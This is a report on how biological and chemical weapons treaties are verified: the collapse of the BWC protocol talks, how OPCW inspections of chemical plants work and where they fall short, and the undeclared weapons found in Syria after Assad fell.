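Mahley also warned that visits would endanger trade secrets. The size of a plant can reveal how much a company expects to sell, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces more cheaply than its rivals. A company could hide sensitive items during a visit, but it could never be sure what the visitors had worked out from what they did see. Hiding things might also look suspicious, and a hostile government or a competitor could exploit that suspicion. American drug companies had reason to worry about foreign visitors after the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994.

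Rosenberg thought that the composite text already met the industry's main demands. Companies were particularly anxious to protect their own strains of microbes, and the text barred visitors from taking samples. Declarations required no confidential information, and most drug factories would not have had to make them. European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals as American ones, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Rosenberg accused American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints to hide their own reasons for opposing the protocol.

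The burden would have been small. Pearson and colleagues estimated that American industry would receive perhaps four visits a year, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, made about 22,000 inspections. The comparison is less helpful on secrecy, because FDA inspectors work for the American government and the protocol's inspectors would have come from many countries. Experience with the CWC is more relevant. Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that CWC inspections had not exposed the secrets of American companies or military sites. He was confident that the government could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol was in place.

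Some American officials exaggerated the risk. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told CNN that the agreement would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that it did not provide for national inspectors. An international staff would have carried out the visits.

Biodefence was harder to settle. The United States had the largest declared programme of any state in the talks, and Mahley said it therefore had the most to lose. Requiring states to declare all their defensive work would put sensitive information at risk, but if they could leave some of it out, a violator could hide a weapons programme there.

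Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft protected the right to do defensive research and did not require any state to reveal its weaknesses. Other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted the terms. The United States already published more about its programme than any other country, and it had asked for the rule limiting full declarations and visits to larger facilities.

This reply does not resolve the conflict that Mahley described. A government that wants to keep some of its defensive laboratories closed has to let other governments do the same, and a closed laboratory can be used for weapons work. Outsiders could not judge how much a declaration would harm the American programme, because the US government did not say which provisions it objected to or why.

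Mahley also feared that the protocol would endanger the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which member countries coordinate controls on exports that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Some delegations wanted the protocol to abolish the group. Rosenberg answered, as did Pearson and colleagues, that the composite text contained no such requirement and left each state to decide how to control its exports. Mahley also doubted that the US Senate would approve the text. Pearson and colleagues blamed the US government for doing little to prepare the Senate during the talks.

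### The dispute over who was to blame

Ward argues instead that the talks were heading for failure well before July 2001, because important participants wanted an agreement that would have damaged the BWC.

Russia wanted to define more than a dozen terms in the BWC and to set the quantities of germs and toxins a facility could hold without suspicion. Ward thought this would replace the treaty's test of purpose with legal loopholes. When Russia presented the definitions in 1995, an angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also tried to leave decisions on investigations to the Security Council, where it has a veto. A later Russian proposal would have excluded evidence from defectors such as Pasechnik.

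Some of the developing countries' proposals would have obliged richer states to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 these countries also proposed giving visits that offered technical help priority over random visits. In any year when enough states asked for help, there would have been no random visits.

Export controls caused the most serious dispute. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to make exporters approve a sale whenever the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. If an exporter still refused, a panel of experts could have overruled it. To win, the exporter would have had to show that the buyer was breaking the BWC, which could have meant revealing intelligence sources.

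Tóth left most of these demands out of his text, and Ward argues that this made agreement impossible. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text. The talks required consensus, so Ward concludes that Western governments would eventually have had to accept a harmful agreement or walk away.

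Other accounts of those months are more hopeful. Rissanen reported in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that the session where the group made its statement ended with applause and some sense of accomplishment. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol at the July session. Rosenberg thought that American silence in the spring had let countries such as China and Iran use the United States as a shield for their own objections.

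Ward himself notes that China and others also challenged the chairmen's drafts in the talks on the CWC and on a nuclear test ban. They won concessions, and both sets of talks produced treaties, but he considers the opposition to Tóth's text broader and stronger.

His evidence makes it likely that the final bargaining would have been difficult and the result weaker than Tóth's text, but it does not establish that the bargaining had to fail. The states that spoke in July supported the text as a basis for agreement, which is less than a promise to sign it, and a single holdout could have blocked consensus. However, the United States refused to accept the text even with changes, which ended the talks before anyone could find out which demands were final.

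Ward and Rosenberg both attribute the failure partly to officials in Washington, who disagreed throughout the 1990s about what kind of protocol they wanted without either side winning. The United States therefore could not lead the Western countries as it had in earlier negotiations. The split may also explain why, by Pearson and colleagues' count, the United States submitted only 16 of the more than 450 working papers, although Mahley said it had raised its objections since 1995. The disagreement continued after the talks ended. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably also have rejected the protocol, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced it.

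The delegates stayed in Geneva until 17 August but could not agree even on a report of their work, because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States.

### From 2001 to the present working group

In September and October 2001, anthrax attacks in the United States made biological weapons an urgent concern. President George W. Bush responded on 1 November with a list of proposals, which *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) sets out in full. He wanted states to pass stricter criminal laws, improve the security of dangerous germs and agree on a code of ethics for scientists. He also proposed a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, but did not include regular visits to declared sites.

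At the review conference that month, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said the protocol would have given violators a stamp of approval. He also accused some BWC members of breaking the treaty. A journalist repeatedly asked him why the United States had not used the BWC's consultation procedure against them, as Cuba had done against the United States in 1997, but Bolton did not answer.

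BWC members returned to compliance and verification at their ninth review conference, held from 28 November to 16 December 2022 (CBW Magazine, *Ninth Review Conference of the States Parties*, 2022), where they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group also covers scientific advances, national laws, help for states that suffer an attack, and international cooperation. The decision to create it left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate unchanged (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Members could therefore legally resume the old negotiations.

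In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Donald Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain in the speech how the system would work.

Software could plausibly search declarations, trade records and scientific publications for inconsistencies, as inspectors did by hand with Iraq's growth medium. It could do this for many countries at once, which would partly answer Mahley's complaint that there are too many facilities to track. But it would depend on the records that governments and companies agreed to share, and someone would still have to visit a suspicious site. Governments would also need a reason to trust a system built by a rival.

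AI has also added to the problem. Khotcholava (2026) includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures must cover, along with threats to agriculture and materiel, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute.

By August 2026 the working group had made progress on a body to review scientific developments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates still disagreed about export controls, much as they had in 2001. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others defended their right to refuse sales that might contribute to weapons.

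The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to agree on recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Delegates were discussing a "path" towards stronger verification measures, but they had no draft inspection system comparable to the one Tóth presented in 2001.

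## How chemical weapons inspections work

The OPCW's inspectors watch states destroy their declared chemical weapons and check that civilian chemical plants are not making new ones. The destruction work is nearly finished, but the plant inspections will continue for as long as the treaty does, because a plant that makes pesticide this year could make chemical weapons next year.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

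Eight states declared chemical weapons after joining the treaty, a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of it. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, largely because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023 at Blue Grass, Kentucky.

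Each state began by declaring where its weapons were and how many it had of each type. Inspectors checked these inventories at the storage sites. They stayed at each destruction plant whenever it was operating, counted the munitions going in, and tested the waste to make sure almost no agent was left.

Some plants burned the agent, while others broke it down with water and other chemicals, which leaves a less toxic liquid that still needs treatment. An American ship, the Cape Ray, treated some of Syria's declared chemicals this way. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors at a British port then checked the identity of the liquid with an instrument that recognises chemicals by how they scatter light.

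The evidence that declared chemical weapons were destroyed is among the strongest in arms control, because the inspectors knew what they were looking for, the owner wanted them to see it, and the destruction was irreversible. Each state had already admitted that the items were weapons, so the inspectors did not have to judge anyone's intentions. However, Syria had left much out of its declaration. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) notes that four countries also remain outside the treaty.

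Japan is still destroying the chemical munitions it abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspectors also return to former weapons factories that states have converted to civilian use, because these can be converted back. They recently visited one in Russia and one in Iraq. The rules for these visits cover factories converted more than ten years ago.

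### The three schedules and the plants outside them

Industrial inspections start from the treaty's three lists of chemicals. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and almost no other use. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the natural poisons ricin and saxitoxin. A state may hold up to one tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medicine and protective work, such as testing gas masks.

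The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* normally requires a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals to do so at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The state may approve additional facilities that make up to 10 kg a year. It does not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine.

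Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have limited commercial uses but could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics.

The last category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are on none of the lists. They are included mainly because of their equipment, which in some plants could be switched to making weapons. The treaty singles out plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. It exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

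The thresholds rise as the chemicals become more common in industry:

| Category | A state must declare | Inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Maximum length of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production facilities, except the smallest laboratories | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Sites handling more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
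| Schedule 3 | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites making more than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year, or with a plant making more than 30 tonnes of a phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compound | Sites making more than 200 tonnes, or with a plant making more than 200 tonnes of such a compound | 120 hours | 24 hours |

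The figures for Schedule 2 come from FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, and those for Schedule 3 from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*. The time limits exclude up to a day for writing the report, and the two sides can agree to extend an inspection.

States update their declarations every year. For Schedules 2 and 3, they report each site's activities over the past year and the activities they expect there in the next. They must also give 180 days' notice of planned changes to a declared Schedule 1 facility, and at least five days' notice of any Schedule 2 activity not in their annual plan. Rules like these are easier to enforce when a change requires moving pipes and ordering new vessels than when it requires editing software.

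### How inspectors choose a plant

The OPCW carries out an initial inspection of every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold, normally within a year of the state first declaring the activity. It then sets the frequency of later inspections according to risk, considering how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can produce, and how easily the owner could convert the equipment to make weapons. It must also keep the timing unpredictable.

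A computer chooses which Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities to inspect, using a weighted random selection. The weights reflect what the OPCW knows about each site and the need to spread inspections fairly around the world. No site can receive more than two of these inspections a year.

Each country also has an annual limit on inspections, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*. The limit for the two categories together is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites the country has declared in them, up to 20. A country with 20 such sites can receive at most four inspections a year, enough to reach each site every five years on average. A country with 500 sites can receive at most 20, enough to reach each site every 25 years on average. The formula limits the burden on countries with large chemical industries,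 but it also means that inspectors visit a smaller share of sites in the countries with the most equipment.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries. It visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 facilities and 130 other production facilities. It reduced inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been working back towards its target of 241 a year, which it plans to reach in 2027. It plans 210 for 2026, but warned in March 2026 that it might fall short because of security problems, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries. The OPCW is also short of money. Members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it used up its entire reserve fund in October.

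These numbers are small compared with the industry. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security counted more than 640 declared plant sites in the United States in an early bulletin for American companies, 97% of them open to inspection. At the 2025 rate, the OPCW would need about three years to visit that many sites even if it inspected nowhere else. India's National Authority CWC reported that the country received 24 inspections in the first eleven months of 2024, 18 of them at other production facilities.

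Inspectors visit sites that handle the more dangerous chemicals much more often. In Britain, they have visited Schedule 1 sites every two or three years on average and Schedule 2 sites every three or four. For the larger categories, the likely gap between visits is about as long as the 28 years implied by the failed biological protocol. However, chemical inspectors can do more on site than that protocol would have allowed, because they can take samples and the host government does not have the final say over everything they see.

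### One inspection, from notice to report

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, explains each stage of an inspection. The OPCW must notify the government at least 48 hours before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site, and officials telephone the company as soon as they hear.

The team usually has two to four members, all full-time OPCW staff with technical training. British officials meet them at the airport, check their papers and compare their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with an approved list. The inspectors hand over a mandate that names the site and the aims of the visit. They are there to check the site's declaration, confirm that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and make sure that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to weapons.

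Two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally stay with the team throughout. They help the inspectors get what they need, but they also make sure the team keeps to the treaty and help the company protect its secrets.

The inspectors know little about the plant when they arrive, because the declaration doesn't describe how the plant makes its products. The company therefore starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's history, layout and production. The inspectors may then tour the site before agreeing an inspection plan with the company.

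During the physical inspection, inspectors can ask to see production lines, control rooms, waste treatment, laboratories and warehouses, including buildings that are no longer in use. They often ask to see first-aid rooms, presumably because a site that handled nerve agents would need antidotes. They do not operate equipment themselves but can watch the staff do so.

The inspectors next check whether the company can account for its chemicals. If a plant started the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, made another 40, used 30 and sold 12, it should have 3 tonnes left. The inspectors compare such figures with production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts going back three years. The UN inspectors in Iraq used similar arithmetic on growth medium, but here the company has to have the paperwork ready.

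A plant that falsified its books would have to make the false figures match its suppliers' and customers' records and the stock in its own warehouse, and keep them consistent for years. This makes it harder to divert chemicals from a declared site.

Companies can protect secrets unrelated to the inspection through managed access, which lets them remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. The full list is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*. Part X governs challenge inspections, but its managed access rules also apply to routine ones.

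Another technique is to let inspectors choose a sample of rooms or filing cabinets at random. If a site has 20 sensitive rooms and the inspectors may enter five, they have a one in four chance of picking any particular room. The company does not know in advance which rooms they will choose, so hiding something in any of them is risky. The inspectors therefore learn something about all 20 rooms while 15 stay private.

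A state may withhold full access during a challenge inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The British guide tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will make inspectors suspicious.

The team writes a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing its inspection. The company and the British officials can correct errors and ask the team to remove sensitive business information irrelevant to compliance. Before the inspectors leave, the officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents without permission. The final report usually follows about two weeks later.

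Small mistakes, such as an out-of-date company name, are common, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious error, such as an undeclared plant doing declarable work, is an "issue requiring further attention" and stays open until the government and the company deal with it. Inspectors record an "uncertainty", the most serious finding, if they could not balance the figures because records were missing, or could not confirm the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals because they lacked access. An uncertainty is very rare and does not prove a violation, but every member state learns that the inspectors could not clear the site. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

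### Testing a sample without revealing the recipe

Inspectors need a chemical sample to find out what is in a tank, because records and tours can't show this. But a sample of a company's product could also reveal how the company makes it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, describes this risk as a critical issue for acceptance of the treaty by the United States and many other countries.

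The standard instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, which come out at different times. The spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each component and records the masses of the pieces. An analyst can identify the compound by comparing the resulting pattern with a library of known patterns. The instrument can detect a compound that makes up only a few parts per million of a sample.

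At first, an analyst looking for a chemical weapon had to study the whole data file in detail and could identify the company's other ingredients. In 1995 Steve Stein of NIST began developing AMDIS, software to do the search automatically. It separates the overlapping signals of compounds that leave the chromatograph at almost the same time, then looks for matches in a library. Mallard, Stein and Toropov explain that they designed it to work without input from an analyst.

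In what the OPCW calls "restricted" mode, inspectors can use the OPCW's own database, which covers chemicals relevant to the treaty, but not the general commercial libraries, which would identify ordinary industrial compounds. If a sample contains 40 compounds and none are in the database, the inspectors learn that the test found no scheduled chemical, but not what the 40 compounds are. If a compound matches, they learn which chemical it is.

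The instrument still measures everything in the sample, so secrecy depends on controlling the software and the stored data, which is why the checks on the inspectors' computers matter. The company's own staff take the sample while inspectors and officials watch, and the analysis normally happens on site. In the procedure the OPCW laboratory describes, analysts divide a sample into eight parts. They use two on site, give one to the host state and keep five in case they need to send some to outside laboratories. If they do, at least two independent laboratories test the sample, which reduces the risk of a false accusation.

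When the output is restricted, a weapon that is missing from the database may go unrecognised, and the OPCW laboratory acknowledges that restricted mode can prevent its chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. The database has data on about 5,000 chemicals, but some entries in the schedules cover whole families with an unlimited number of possible members. Impurities can also produce a false match, which may lead one government to wrongly accuse another.

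Inspectors rarely take samples. They first tried sampling at Schedule 2 sites in July 2006, nine years after the treaty took effect, in an 18-month trial described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). In about 2014, the OPCW carried out eight to ten sampling missions a year. In 2025, six of its 200 industrial inspections involved sampling, as planned. Most companies therefore have little reason to expect a test, although they can't rule one out.

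The idea could be useful for AI because a developer might accept a test that answers one question about a model and reveals nothing else. But chemists have an advantage, because the same molecule produces nearly the same pattern every time, while an AI model's answers depend on how the tester asks.

### How the industry came to accept inspections

Governments practised many of these procedures before agreeing to them. In 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty with very intrusive inspections, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted that states should have no right to refuse a challenge inspection. From 1988, many negotiating governments held trial inspections at chemical plants at home and reported the results in Geneva. Britain also held practice inspections at its military sites. These practice inspections helped to show that a host could protect unrelated secrets without turning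 inspectors away, which became the basis of managed access.

The chemical industry helped design the system. Companies opened their plants for trial inspections, and trade associations advised negotiators on how plants worked and what they could reasonably report. Company representatives publicly supported a ban at a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in 1989. By the time the treaty opened for signature in 1993, the larger firms knew roughly what an inspection would involve.

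The final rules met many of their concerns. Most plants get five days' notice of an inspection, which can last no more than 24 hours. They declare their output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so competitors learn little from them. Inspections of the other production facilities began only in the fourth year of the treaty, after the OPCW had gained experience with the scheduled chemicals.

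Companies also had commercial reasons to support the treaty, including not wanting the public to associate them with poison gas. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a company whose government stayed out would lose customers. The main American trade association used this argument when it urged the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Inspections cost the industry fairly little, since even a country with as many chemical plants as Britain receives only about ten a year.

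The trials, like the later practice visits to biological sites, were better evidence about the burden on honest hosts than about the chance of catching a cheat. The short visits and high thresholds that made the system acceptable to industry also account for some of its gaps.

### Known gaps

Flexible plants are the hardest part of the industry to inspect. Many chemical companies make a series of products in the same vessels and can switch between them fairly quickly. Inspectors at one of the "other" production facilities have a day to understand the site. They can see its records only if the host agrees that this would help, and they must negotiate access to areas beyond the main plants. Even if they find nothing wrong, the company could change its production the following month, and the next inspection may be decades away.

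The thresholds add to the problem because they depend on a plant's production last year rather than its capacity. A site whose only relevant plant makes 100 tonnes of a phosphorus compound a year must be declared, but it is below the threshold for routine inspection. Yet the treaty can treat a plant as a weapons factory if it can make just one tonne of a chemical weapon a year. The high threshold keeps the number of inspectable sites manageable, but it leaves out some small plants that would be useful to a violator.

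Inspectors also depend on governments to find the plants. By November 2025, 131 of the treaty's 193 members had passed comprehensive laws to carry it out. The other 62 had only partial measures or none, so some may be unable to make companies report what they produce. Inspectors could visit an undeclared site through a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one. The OPCW's *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification*, by a group of its scientific advisers, describes the value of using public information as well as declarations, as other international organisations do. Company websites and trade publications could help reveal a plant that a government has missed, though probably not one that it is hiding.

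Riot control agents, such as tear gas, are largely outside the inspection system. Police may use them, but the treaty forbids their use as a method of warfare, so the legality of a tear gas grenade depends on how it is used. States must declare which of these chemicals they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of their stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify that states use them only for law enforcement.

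The war in Ukraine has made this gap more serious. Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using riot control agents on the battlefield. After three visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed in reports issued between November 2024 and June 2025 that grenade and soil samples from near the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the OPCW's teams checked that nobody had tampered with them. The teams identified the chemical but did not try to establish who had used it. Regular inspections of stocks might reveal that a large quantity was missing, but not where it had gone.

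Some states have also declared chemicals for riot control that do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, which covers chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects wear off quickly. In 2014 the OPCW's scientific advisers examined an initial list of 59 chemicals and found that only 17 met the definition. Drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, do not meet the definition because they can cause serious lasting harm. In 2021 the treaty's members decided that spraying such drugs as an aerosol for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty. The OPCW has since warned that fentanyl and similar drugs are becoming faster, easier and cheaper to make, which threatens its ability to verify compliance.

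Inspections can also miss new weapons. The ban covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, called schedules, but routine declarations and laboratory tests rely heavily on those lists. Epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog, is not on the schedules, though it is more toxic than VX and a chemist can make it in a laboratory. Using it to kill someone would violate the treaty, but a state does not have to declare a small laboratory that produces it, and a test limited to scheduled chemicals would not identify it.

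Members can amend the schedules, but did not do so until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, and the changes took effect in June 2020. Listing whole families prevents chemists from evading the list by slightly altering a known molecule. British law goes further by requiring a licence for chemicals that share a structure with those in Schedule 1, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. This rule applies to people in Britain but gives the OPCW no additional right to inspect plants elsewhere.

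## Undeclared chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. But Syria had been hiding chemical weapons for most of the previous decade and had attacked its own towns with some of them. Several governments had also accused Russia of poisoning people with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

### What Syria gave up in 2013

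On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed more than a thousand people by most estimates. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped negotiate a deal for Syria to join the CWC and surrender its chemical weapons instead. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined on 14 September, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later.

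Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents and mustard gas. The civil war made it too dangerous to destroy most of them in Syria, so ships carried them abroad. The last shipment left in June 2014, and foreign plants finished the destruction by January 2016. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Assad's government could no longer use those 1,300 tonnes, whatever else it had kept.

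The OPCW doubted early on that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which questioned Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with the documents. By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times because of what investigators discovered, and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

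One of the open issues concerned an underground site called al-Nasiriyah 1, which Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck the site a month earlier and destroyed two gas cylinders from a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen those cylinders about 60 km away and had told Syria not to move them.

### Finding out who used the weapons

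Chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, while the declared chemicals were still leaving the country. Destroying the stockpile could not have prevented them, because Syria was free to keep chlorine for purposes such as treating water. The sarin attacks of March and April 2017 weakened the case for inspections more. They came more than a year after Syria's declared sarin ingredients were destroyed, so the attackers must have used ingredients that somebody had hidden or made since.

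The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014, but it could determine only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, not who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify the attackers. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Part of the evidence was a match between impurities in samples from the town and data that chemists had kept from the 2014 disarmament work on the sarin ingredient Syria surrendered. Inspecting the declared stockpile had therefore given investigators a way to trace chemical weapons that Syria had not declared.

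Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate a few weeks later. In June 2018, the CWC's members voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the OPCW itself, at a special session where no state had a veto.

The resulting Investigation and Identification Team asks whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular party carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. It has reported on seven attacks and blamed Syrian government forces for six and the armed group Islamic State for the other. Its latest report, which the OPCW published in January 2026, covers an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier, on 1 October 2016. The team found that a helicopter under the control of an elite air force unit had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more.

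Assad's government and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. China has also objected to the process. Its deputy ambassador to the UN said in June 2026 that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

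The team's mandate covers only Syria. Members would have to take a new decision before the OPCW could set up a similar investigation elsewhere, such as in Ukraine. The OPCW also needs a properly supported request from a member before its staff can investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

The findings about Syria had modest consequences. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. According to Newsday, no member had received such a penalty before. Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that the Security Council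 failed to agree on stricter measures because Russia supported Syria.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and the OPCW wrote to the new authorities the next day. Its director-general visited Damascus in February 2025 with a member of the attribution team. Syria had not let the team into the country in the seven years since the team was created.

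By November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites, 15 of which Syria had never declared, collected documents, and interviewed people who had worked in the weapons programme. The OPCW concluded that the former government had deliberately left out many important parts of the programme and had kept trying to mislead inspectors about its size. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others may have been involved.

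Access did not always produce evidence. In August 2025, experts who had worked for Assad told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the Syrians to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The cylinders disappeared within five months even though the government wanted to cooperate, so one that wanted to hide them would have had little difficulty.

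Other finds were more conclusive. Samples from buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and further samples from the same barrels contained a second. The new authorities handed over more than 57,000 pages of documents. Inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region, but a team returned in early May and visited several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country.

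There, Syrian and OPCW teams recovered more than 70 hidden rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The teams also found hexamine, which Assad's forces were known to use as a stabiliser when making sarin. Fadel Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the discoveries prove the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud.

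In August 2026 inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. According to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026), the mission dealt with a category of weapons that includes unfilled munitions. An empty bomb designed for sarin is still a chemical weapon under the treaty, so the count does not imply 42 bombs full of nerve agent. Syria has since found another production facility and a further chemical used to make nerve agents.

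Inspectors identified more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA. Later that month, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, as Shatta (2026) reported in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*.

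Syria regained its voting rights at the OPCW on 9 July 2026. Under the 2021 decision, it should first have completed the steps that the OPCW's council had demanded in 2020, but in late May the OPCW reported that it had completed none of them. Members had changed the rule in November 2025 so that the council could take progress into account. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the council cited a change in circumstances. Restoring the rights was a reasonable way to treat a government that was helping inspectors to expose its predecessor, but Syria's declaration is still incomplete. In May, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised since 2014 were unresolved. By June, inspectors had visited 32 suspected sites, according to Syrian officials quoted by Rudaw, and still had most of the list to visit.

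### Novichok

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent, the largest stockpile in the world. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all of it. On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Someone had smeared a nerve agent on his front door handle. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent.

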